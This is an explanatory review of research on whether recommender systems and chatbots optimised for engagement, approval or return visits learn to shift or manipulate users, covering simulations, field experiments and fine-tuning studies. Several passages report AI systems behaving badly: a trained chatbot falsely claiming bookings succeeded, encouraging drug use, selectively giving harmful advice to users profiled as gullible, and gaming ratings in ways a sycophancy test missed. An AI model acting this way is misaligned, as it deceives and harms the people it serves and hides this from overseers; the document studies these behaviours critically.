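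To see both effects together, suppose the writing assistant can also send a misleading alert about serious errors in a draft. The user hurries to open the document, which gains the assistant 3 units that day. The user then trusts and relies on the assistant less, which loses it 1 unit a day for the next seven days. The table uses these invented numbers to compare one such alert with the dependence strategy.

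| Horizon | Net gain from a misleading alert | Net gain from dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 | −2 |
| 4 days | 0 | −8 |
| 8 days | −4 | −16 |
| 30 days | −4 | 0 |
| 90 days | −4 | 60 |

A developer who moved from a one-day to a 90-day horizon would get rid of the alerts but give the system a reason to create dependence. Between five and 29 days, neither strategy is worthwhile, so a developer who knew these figures could choose a horizon in that range. Another product might have no such range. If one irritating day were enough to make the user dependent, creating dependence would be worthwhile at any horizon above three days. Alerts are worthwhile at any horizon below four days, so every horizon of a whole number of days would make one of the two strategies worthwhile.

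As the horizon grows, the incentive to influence the user can also appear and then disappear. In one of Carroll and colleagues' worked examples, the reward from the changed user declines with each step. Influence is impossible at a horizon of one step and does not increase total reward at two to five. It increases total reward at six to 15 steps but not at 16, because by then the decline has cancelled out the earlier gains.

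A system can learn some kinds of influence without a long horizon. For example, a chatbot trained on single replies can learn to flatter, because flattery can win approval in the same conversation. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence the user.

### How the pressure arises without planning

The argument requires only that training or selection favour behaviour that leads to high scores, even if the software never plans to make its user dependent. Training or selection can do this in at least three ways.

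The most direct way is explicit reinforcement learning over a long horizon. If taking over paragraphs raises the total reward by making users dependent, training makes that behaviour more common, whether or not the model represents dependence at all. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) demonstrates something similar in a simulation of media recommendations. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much long-run reward each action will bring, learned a recommendation policy that altered the simulated users' content preferences.

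A developer can also create a long horizon by repeatedly retraining a model that looks only one step ahead. In 2016, for example, YouTube trained its recommender on watch time over a whole session. Such a system estimates the session's watch time for each available video and shows the video with the highest estimate. It doesn't plan which videos to show later, but the session's watch time depends on them, so each estimate contains some information about what will follow.

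The developer then collects data on how people respond to the new choices and retrains the estimates. The new estimates reflect the system's improved behaviour later in the session, which leads to better choices earlier, and the cycle repeats. Carroll and colleagues show that this process is equivalent to a standard method in reinforcement learning. If the estimates are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that long-horizon training would have found. By the same logic, an assistant that chose each suggestion by its predicted effect on 90-day reliance could acquire a 90-day horizon through retraining. In practice, accurate estimates are hard to make, users and content keep changing, and recommenders filter and reorder their choices for other reasons. Nobody has established how much these complications weaken the effect.

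Retraining also means that a system learns from people it has already affected. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by ending up with more predictable users. Its users can become more predictable on average even if no individual changes, because those who are hard to predict may leave. Likewise, if everyone who hoped to learn from the writing assistant stopped using it, average reliance among the remaining users would rise even if nobody's preferences had changed.

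Krueger and colleagues tested when a myopic learner would start to exploit such effects. They used a repeated game in which the learner chooses at each step whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses half a point immediately but adds a full point to the next step. A learner that counts only the current reward should always defect, even though it would earn more over time by cooperating. The learner's whole policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting.

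Ordinary training almost always produced defection, as intended. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. Each learner was a single number, so it couldn't plan, and its own training still counted only the current reward. The cooperation came entirely from the selection process, which favoured learners that happened to give up reward now for more later.

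Myopia sometimes failed even without selection. In 10 of 30 runs, a learner using a myopic form of Q-learning mostly cooperated, though the starting conditions were chosen to make failure possible. The learner tended to repeat its last action, so it often cooperated right after cooperating, when rewards were high. The algorithm then credited the current action with a reward that the previous one had produced.

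Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased the user's interest in its topic, and users became more loyal if they liked what they saw. The researchers ran 20 recommenders in parallel and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. This selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and changed the mix of users more quickly. At a given level of accuracy, selection increased the drift when accuracy was above 60% and reduced it when accuracy was lower. Because the researchers built the drift into the simulation, the result shows that selection can amplify it, but not how strong it is in real readers.

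Companies apply similar selection when they keep whichever version of a product brings back the most users. *Position* argues that retention goals and interface metrics already affect which model behaviour gets rewarded. However, it mainly blames short horizons, because these measures favour quick, agreeable exchanges while long-term outcomes go largely unmeasured. Both concerns can hold, since a company could end up selecting for flattery if it uses immediate ratings and for dependence if it uses return visits.

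Selection between versions is a much weaker force than training. A company that ran back-to-back 90-day trials could choose only about four times a year, and only among versions its developers had already built. If none of those versions made users more dependent than the others did, the trial couldn't favour dependence.

### Where the argument can fail

A longer horizon leads a system to change its user only if the user can be changed, training or selection finds a policy that changes them, and the changed user produces a higher score.

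Some preferences are hard to change. A programmer will probably go on wanting code that runs, and an assistant that someone opens twice a month has few chances to alter their habits. Friends, work and the rest of the internet also affect what people want, and may matter far more than a single product. Habits of use can still change within weeks, as they did in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, but that experiment used money to change them. It is harder to know what an algorithm could do by choosing posts or replies.

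Even if a user can be changed, the strategy that benefits the system may be hard to find. Suppose a user becomes dependent only after 10 consecutive days of irritating behaviour. A system that had a one-in-ten chance of behaving this way each day would complete the sequence about once in ten billion attempts, and until then the behaviour would only worsen its results. A version that always behaved this way would complete the sequence with every user. Testing whole versions can therefore reveal a delayed benefit that random day-to-day variation would miss.

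The benefit also has to stand out from the ordinary variation between users. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a trial needs about 40,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. That is feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of users but not for a small one. In addition, a system that still predicts people's present tastes poorly can usually improve more by learning those tastes than by changing them, which fits the 60% threshold in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. If that is right, the incentive to change users would become more important as systems improved.

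Some set-ups do not reward a system for changing its user. In *ProPerSim*, for example, the characters are fixed, so an assistant cannot earn reward by changing them. An assistant trained on them could still change real people once in use.

The last condition depends on what the developer measures. An assistant scored on the user's unaided writing would not raise its score by making the user dependent on it.

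Making users dependent can also fail to benefit a developer that does measure reliance, because people can leave. Suppose an ordinary user is worth 10 units a day and a dependent one 11. If making users dependent drives away one in ten who would otherwise have stayed, the average across the original group falls to 9.9. The developer would then do better to leave its users' habits alone, provided it still counted the people who had left.

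## Have recommender systems been shown to shift what people want?

Recommender systems are the longest-documented case of companies optimising people's behaviour beyond the next click. Several companies have published what they rewarded their systems for and how much use rose as a result. Those figures don't measure whether what users want also changed, so evidence on that has to come from simulations and from experiments on real users.

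### From the next click to the next visit

A large recommender usually works in stages. A candidate generator picks a few hundred items out of millions, and a ranker puts them in order. YouTube's ranker used to be myopic, scoring each video by the immediate engagement it was likely to bring. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live test of a replacement that also counted predicted engagement on later visits, up to a fixed number of days ahead. The discount on later engagement depended on how much time had passed, not on how many visits came in between. Engagement at time t₂ counted for

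$$\gamma^{(t_2-t_1)/c}$$

times as much as the same engagement at t₁, where γ is a number below 1 and c sets the time scale. The old and new rankers had the same network design and the same information about users, so the test compared two objectives and little else. Over three weeks, people who got the long-term version had sessions with significantly more engagement time.

In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018), Chen, Beutel and colleagues, another team at YouTube, trained one of the site's candidate generators with an algorithm that makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. The reward reflected clicks, watch time and other activity, added up over the next four to ten hours, and was zero for a video the user ignored.

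The model had to learn from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown. Without a correction, it would have favoured the videos they showed often, because those had more chances to earn reward. The team therefore weighted each logged recommendation by how likely the new policy was to make it, divided by how likely the earlier recommenders had been to make it. A further correction, which accounted for YouTube showing many videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%. Both versions in the test used the same reward, so this gain came from the correction and not from the longer horizon. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the team's successive gains can't be summed, because each improved version became the control for the next test.

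Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, went further and rewarded its recommender for bringing people back. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained a policy to shorten the time between the end of one session and the start of the next. The policy doesn't choose videos directly. Eight other models predict how the user will respond to each candidate, such as whether they will like it or comment on it, and the policy decides how much weight each prediction gets. The app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted scores. The policy's objective is to minimise

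$$T_1 + \gamma T_2 + \gamma^2 T_3 + \cdots$$

where T₁ is the gap after the first session, T₂ the gap after the second, and so on. The team set γ at 0.95, which corresponds to a horizon of roughly 20 sessions.

Return times are a noisy signal, since people also open an app because it's the weekend or because something is in the news. To deal with this, the team compared each gap between visits with a predicted one and trained separate policies for heavy and light users. It also kept watch time and interactions as an extra reward, because these can be measured immediately, while a return can take days.

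In a live test against a standard method of tuning the weights, the policy increased how often people opened the app by 0.45% and the number of daily users by 0.2%. One-day retention rose by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%. These changes are small, but Cai and colleagues report that even 0.01% is statistically significant for retention on such platforms, and Kuaishou adopted the system fully. They also ran a stripped-down version in a simulator built from logged data to see what the longer horizon contributed. Counting later sessions as well as the next one shortened the average gap between visits from 2.00 days to 1.96.

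The live gains grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply until day 100, when the increase in app openings levelled off. The paper attributes the growth to continued training. Users gradually forming a habit could have produced a similar curve, and the test could not distinguish between the two explanations.

A related method explicitly aims to change the user. In *PrefRec*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022) train a reward model on pairs of user histories, with a person or a program marking the better one in each pair. A history in which someone goes from rare to frequent use of the app ranks above one in which use declines. The paper treats rising use as a sign of satisfaction, but a habit the user regrets could produce the same history.

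### What more recent systems optimise

YouTube has since extended reinforcement learning to more of the site. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a ranker that YouTube launched first on the page where people watch videos, then on the home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed. The ranker is designed to maximise the long-run total of a reward based mainly on users' satisfaction with what they watch.

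The ranker compares what is likely to happen if the user clicks on a video with what is likely to happen if they leave the page. Leaving isn't worth zero, because the user may come back later through another page. The difference between the two predicted totals is called the lift, and the ranker sorts videos by

$$\frac{p_{\text{click}}}{p_{\text{click}} + p_{\text{leave}}} \times \text{lift}$$

Suppose a user who looks at video A has a 20% chance of clicking and a 20% chance of leaving, and the video's lift is 4, which gives it a score of 2. Video B has only a 10% chance of a click and a lift of 3, but the user has just a 2.5% chance of leaving, so it scores 2.4 and ranks first. A ranker based only on clicks would have put A first.

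The first version of this system beat YouTube's previous ranking formula by 0.21% on the satisfaction measure, and adding the chance that a user would leave improved on that version by another 0.66%. By 2024, some of the largest platforms were using long-horizon reinforcement learning, but Wu and colleagues note that most deployed systems, including those at Meta and Pinterest, still combined short-term predictions using a formula with tuned weights.

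Later work often optimises only to the end of a session. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a live test comparing a policy trained to maximise reward over a whole session with one that always picked the video most likely to be saved. Under the session-level policy, people watched 8.85% more videos, and views lasting at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) addresses the problem Chen and colleagues faced at YouTube, and tries to correct for old recommenders' biases over several steps at once.

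Simple measures of use still matter too. *KuaiFormer* (2024), which describes a newer candidate generator at Kuaishou, calls watch time the most critical metric and considers a rise of about 0.1% satisfactory. In a one-week test on 10% of users, the new model raised watch time by 0.13% to 0.41%, depending on the part of the app.

### Two simulations and what they assume

None of these companies reported whether users' tastes had changed. Outside researchers have mostly studied this with simulated users, whose preferences they can read directly.

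Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans built the simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A recommender recommends 30 posts to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a point for every click. There are five kinds of user. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others.

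The simulation has a rule that when left-wing or right-wing users see a post from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on posts from their own. The recommender wasn't given this rule but learned to exploit it. For the two left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their preferences. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half it went back to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and left the centrist's preferences alone, because the rule didn't apply to centrists. The strategy also carried over to users who were not part of its training.

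How much the recommender gains from tampering depends on the strength of the rule. Showing the "strong left" user a right-wing post loses 0.3 expected clicks, since the chance of a click is 10% instead of 40%. Suppose the post makes the user 10% more likely to click on left-wing posts, which raises that chance from 40% to 44%. The recommender then gains 0.04 expected clicks on each later left-wing post and recovers the loss after eight of them. If the effect were 1% instead of 10%, recovering the loss would take 75 left-wing posts, more than the session's 30 steps allow.

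Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research including a 2018 field experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who paid Twitter users to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from the other political side. Republicans became noticeably more conservative, while Democrats became slightly more liberal, though the change among Democrats wasn't statistically significant. The simulation, however, applies the effect to both sides and after every post.

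Tampering also earned little more reward than a crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the tampering policy even though a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. At least in this simulation, a company could have avoided the tampering with little loss of engagement.

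*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before a company releases it. The method starts with ordinary logs of what people saw and chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. The researchers have to assume a separate formula that converts those preferences into the chance of choosing each item on offer. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones.

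The network can then simulate a recommender that nobody has used yet. It predicts what a user would choose from the new recommender's first selection, adds that choice to the user's history, updates its estimate of the user's preferences, and repeats. Doing this for many users shows how the new recommender would be likely to change their preferences.

To judge whether a change is suspicious, Carroll and colleagues compare it with changes that they consider relatively safe. One baseline is no change at all. The other is the way preferences would develop if the recommender picked items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. They then train a recommender to maximise the sum of three scores for each item that the user chooses:

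$$x_t \cdot u_t \; + \; x_t \cdot u_0 \; + \; x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}}$$

The chosen item x and the user's preferences u are both lists of numbers, and their product is high when the item suits the preferences. Each chosen item gets three scores, one against the user's current preferences, one against their initial preferences, and one against the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. A recommender that gets people to like something they would never otherwise have liked does well on the first score and badly on the other two.

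The table gives the totals for four simulated recommenders. "Long-horizon" means trained with reinforcement learning, and the penalised versions use all three scores.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
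| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but it did so by changing users' preferences so that they liked recommendations their former selves would have disliked. The myopic one shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely prevented the shift, but it also reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%, to less than the ordinary myopic one achieved. The paper describes this as a slight loss, but companies that treat gains of 0.1% as successes would probably consider it a large one.

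These four recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A company would have to train on the network's predictions instead, and the penalty still worked when the researchers did this. The network overestimated the unpenalised long-horizon system's total, predicting 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, but it still ranked the penalised system higher.

Users in this simulation drift towards preferences they expect the feed to satisfy, unlike those in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. The researchers also made users' choices more predictable under some preferences than others, which gave the recommender an incentive to shift users towards those preferences. They acknowledge that they designed the set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on this incentive. To make people like something, a recommender in this simulation should show them more of it, whereas one in Kasirzadeh and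 Evans's should show them the opposite. In both simulations, a long-horizon system can learn to exploit the way its users change, but neither simulation can establish how real people change, or how strongly.

Applying the method to real people would raise further problems. Its assumed link between preferences and choices would have to account for people who click on things they don't want. It also treats a random feed as the natural one, which is odd because hardly anybody finds their news or music at random.

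A recommender could also shift opinions because its owner wants it to. In the thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) rewarded simulated recommenders specifically for moving users' political beliefs. Sparr presents this as a future risk and doesn't claim that any platform is doing it.

### What field experiments have found

Most experiments on real users concern political attitudes. In a 2023 *Science* paper, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. For three months, some of them got a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political polarisation, knowledge and other main attitudes did not change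 significantly.

In a study published in *Nature* the same year, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced how much Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, also for three months. Among about 23,000 participants, they found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party. Naijia Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 using a copy of YouTube they had built. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, politically slanted recommendations had only limited effects on opinions about policy.

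These results count against the idea that ranking quickly transforms people's politics. The Facebook and Instagram experiments did change people's feeds, and their samples were large enough to detect all but small effects. A sample of 20,000 split evenly can reliably detect a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations. Smaller effects could have gone undetected, and they could add up over years. The participants had also used ranked feeds for a long time before the experiments, and a few months without one may not undo any effects it had already had. Meta, which owns both platforms, also temporarily changed its ranking around the election, so the comparison group's feed wasn't entirely typical.

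Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the feed changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. This shows that the order of posts can affect feelings, though the researchers, rather than X's algorithm, chose the order.

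Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested X's ranking algorithm in a 2023 experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026. They assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and became more conservative on some questions, such as which policies mattered most and how to view the war in Ukraine. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off. This may also help explain why turning off ranking on Facebook changed so little. Neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

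The X experiment is the strongest evidence here that a deployed ranking algorithm can change what people think. The earlier audit of Twitter couldn't test this because it measured only what users saw and how they reacted to it. But the X experiment doesn't show that changing users' opinions helped the algorithm meet its objective. X's ranking might promote conservative posts because they attract clicks from users with their existing views, and the shift in opinion would then be a side effect.

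There is less evidence about tastes. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports that ranking one shelf of podcast suggestions by predicted long-term listening increased people's total podcast listening by 1.7% in the eighth week. Early measurements can badly underestimate such effects, according to the paper. The increase may have come from listeners acquiring a taste for podcasts or just finding better ones.

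### Why the missing evidence is hard to collect

The companies' own papers leave little doubt that some deployed recommenders optimise long-term engagement, over horizons that run from a few hours to about 20 visits. The size of the gains is less certain, because companies may prefer to publish their successes. The formal argument and the simulations give good reason to think this kind of optimisation could favour changing users, provided real people can be changed in ways that increase engagement.

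The evidence doesn't establish that any deployed recommender has raised its score by changing what its users want. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how far unwanted influence on preferences happens in practice. The X experiment has since measured an influence on attitudes, but not whether that influence contributed to engagement.

It is hard to show that recommenders shift what people want, partly because learning a taste and creating one leave similar records. If someone watches more and more chess videos, the recommender may have discovered an interest or produced it. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering would separate the two. A recommender exploits tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have led to in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. Researchers can simulate that world, but they can't observe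 it on a real platform, because users' preferences change.

An experiment on real users could come close to answering this question by randomly assigning them to two recommenders that differ only in how far ahead they optimise. After some months, both groups would get the same neutral selection, and researchers would check whether the groups chose differently and whether that difference explained the extra engagement under the longer-horizon recommender. Outsiders can't run this experiment because they can't retrain a platform's recommender. A browser extension can only reorder the posts that a platform has already sent. Automated test accounts, a common tool for auditing recommendations, can record what a platform shows to different kinds of user, but they have no preferences to change.

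The companies could run the experiment themselves. YouTube's 2019 test already compared two rankers that differed in little besides their objective, but it lasted only three weeks and the reported outcome was engagement.

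## What have chatbots learned when tuned to users' approval and return visits?

Outsiders can't retrain YouTube's recommender, but they can download an open chatbot and train it on any feedback they like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model that Meta released in 2024. They rewarded it for pleasing users who sometimes approve of bad replies, to see what it would learn.

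### Training on simulated thumbs

Testing this on real people would have been expensive and, for some of the topics, ethically doubtful, so language models played the users. One model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then used a training method called KTO to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The retrained model held a new batch of conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising. A company that releases a chatbot, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users and retrains on them follows much the same cycle.

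The team built four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations between them.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as drinking or gambling | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Good news, although the booking system had failed | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
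| Advice on actions | Replies that came after the user had taken a risk and enjoyed it | To play down the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The results could be extreme. In therapy talk, a chef who had promised his wife he would stay off heroin asked about taking a little before a critic's visit, and the trained model called it a great idea. In the booking setting, the model told a couple it had reserved their anniversary table, although the restaurant's system had returned an error they couldn't see. When a transplant patient wondered about skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine, the model suggested taking a little break.

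Harmful replies emerged within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it went on, even though the original model behaved well in nearly all of these situations and KTO can only reinforce replies that a model happens to produce. Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

In three of the settings, users rewarded what the model had just told them. The advice setting is closer to the argument about horizons, because the model's first reply affected what the user did next, and users who had taken the risk rated later replies more highly. The model therefore gained by influencing the user over a horizon of two steps. But it gained only because the researchers had made the harmful choice turn out pleasantly in the simulation, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

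### Singling out the susceptible

Many people who ask for help would rather hear a hard truth than get encouragement to drink. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mixed population, in which as few as 2% of users rewarded harmful support. Each user came with a short profile, similar to ChatGPT's memory, and the profiles of susceptible users contained hints that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave the others sensible advice.

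To illustrate this, the researchers gave the model two almost identical versions of a user called Mateo, one independent and one gullible, who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. The model praised the independent Mateo for recognising the harm and offered to explore what lay behind his anger. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

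An invented example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate a harmful reply 9 and an honest one 5, while everyone else rates the harmful reply 2 and the honest one 8. Honest replies to everyone get an average rating of 7.94, and harmful replies to everyone get 2.14. Harmful replies to the susceptible users and honest replies to the rest get 8.02. Training can achieve this small gain by changing how the model replies to one kind of profile, without lowering other users' ratings, and a developer watching the average would see a slight improvement.

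The model learned to target susceptible users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In one follow-up, half of the users were susceptible and the only clue was their favourite colour, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. In another, all users opened with the same kinds of message and differed only in how they reacted. After a second turn, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

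Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. A personalised assistant has a lot of information about its users, and the same profile that helps it recommend a nearby restaurant can also indicate which users will reward bad advice.

### Two attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first tried adding standard safety data to every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up as much as three-quarters of the total. It did make the model look safer on one common test of sycophancy, where a lower score is better. The original model scored 0.14, and the model with added safety data scored 0.06. The model that targeted 2% of users scored 0.13, so its developer would have had no warning from this test.

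The researchers also had a second language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from inventing successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking at all. For example, it warned someone who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. Users would eventually discover a false booking but might never suspect this kind of advice.

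The filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations about therapy and politics, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through.

### What the simulation can establish

The experiment shows that training on approval can produce manipulation when some users reward it, but not how many real users would reward it or how strongly. Its users were language models following prompts, and the chatbot was much smaller than those people use today.

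The conversations were also only one or two turns long. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to 10 steps, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly. They call the model's behaviour "feedback gaming", meaning that it exploited the way users already judge replies, and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing what a user values. The results are therefore good evidence that a chatbot can learn to exploit its users' ratings, but no evidence that it can learn to change those users over months.

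More conversation turns don't necessarily make the reward a better guide to quality. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling chatbot using a reward model that predicts which replies clinical psychologists would prefer. They checked the chatbot's quality with MindEval, a test based on whole mental health conversations. When they trained on single replies, the reward model's score kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%.

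The team then let the chatbot write up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, and rewarded the average score. There was reason to expect this to help, because the reward model's input now included the chatbot's earlier replies, so it could have marked down an opening that kept recurring. But the MindEval score again rose at first and then fell while the reward model's score climbed, and some of the same habits came back, such as asking several questions at once.

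Correcting the reward model did not help either. The researchers retrained it with about 15,000 extra comparisons that illustrated the bad habits, but the chatbot then developed mostly different ones and its MindEval score fell again. Penalties that the researchers updated during training worked better.

This reward came from experts' preferences rather than patients' approval, so the experiment is more about proxies in general than about flattery. The experiment also extended the horizon by only a few replies within one conversation, but it still shows that adding up an imperfect score over more turns does not remove the imperfection.

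### Hearts and thumbs from real people

Meta's work on heart emojis ended with a test on real users, in which each version of the chatbot answered at least a million prompts. Han and colleagues compared a version trained without the heart reward with two trained with it, one weighting it moderately and the other aggressively. The moderate version raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and the aggressive version raised it by 28%, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

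The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The aggressive version also started to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving. People often use a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. "Bye" appeared in 0.7% of the original chatbot's replies and 2.8% of the aggressive version's. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

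Meta had chosen hearts partly because they were linked with retention, but training on them produced a chatbot that tried to end conversations. The live test measured hearts but not retention, so the effect on return visits is unknown. Still, a link between two measures in ordinary use may not hold once a chatbot is trained to increase one of them.

Real users also approve of replies that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. When a conversation risked distorting the user's picture of reality, the most common reason was that Claude had validated what the user already believed; Claude seldom made things up.

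Some users asked for ready-made messages to partners or relatives and accepted them with words like "perfect". In about 50 cases, users reported back after sending a message that Claude had drafted or coached, and many of them regretted it immediately. Such cases were very rare, but a thumbs-up given before sending a message can't reflect how the user feels about it afterwards.

### Does approval create the flattery?

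Training on approval can increase sycophancy without being its main source. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training, to find out when sycophancy appears. Such models first learn to predict large amounts of text, then imitate example conversations, and then learn from preferences between replies.

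After learning to imitate example conversations, but before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% as much sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

This weakens the idea that chatbots flatter people simply because raters like it. However, the example conversations may contain flattery that earlier models learned from raters. OpenAI, for instance, trains its models on ideal responses written by people or existing models. The three open models also learned from fixed collections of preferences, whereas a company that keeps retraining on its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can reinforce whatever those users reward.

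It also matters whose preferences are collected. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement, since confirming a correct claim isn't sycophantic. In votes from Chatbot Arena, an open website where people compare models, people preferred the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one, by 8.6 percentage points overall and by 23.4 points when the replies were to invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Annotators from five countries, recruited for a dataset about diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims, by 2.3 points.

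The website's visitors chose the reply they personally liked, which is close to what a thumbs-up button records. The annotators may have acted more like judges. If so, replacing paid annotators with ordinary users could make chatbots more sycophantic even if both groups had the same values.

Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before their question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, without any further training. An assistant with a memory may therefore be more agreeable even before anyone has rewarded it for agreeing.

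### Chai's longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to make the chatbots more engaging.

Their chatbot writes four possible replies to each message. A reward model scores them, and the app shows the user the one with the highest score. This changes which replies users see without changing the chatbot itself. The company trained the reward model on logs of millions of conversations. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user then sent at least two more messages, and in another, if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply.

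With a reward model, conversations were up to 70% longer than without one, and up to 30% more users were still active on day 30. The two figures come from different tests, although the paper's summary presents the second as a consequence of the first. The company tracked retention for three reward models, each with its own group of new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
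|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did least for retention. Avoiding replies that people rejected barely lengthened conversations but brought many more people back. The retention figures have margins of about ±4.5 points, so the second and third rows may not differ, but the first is clearly lower than the third. At least here, keeping people in a conversation and getting them to return the next month were partly different achievements.

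The reward model's horizon was only a message or two. When versions beat the previous record for conversation length, the company compared their retention over 30 days. It therefore selected for retention over a much longer horizon than that of the reward used for each reply.

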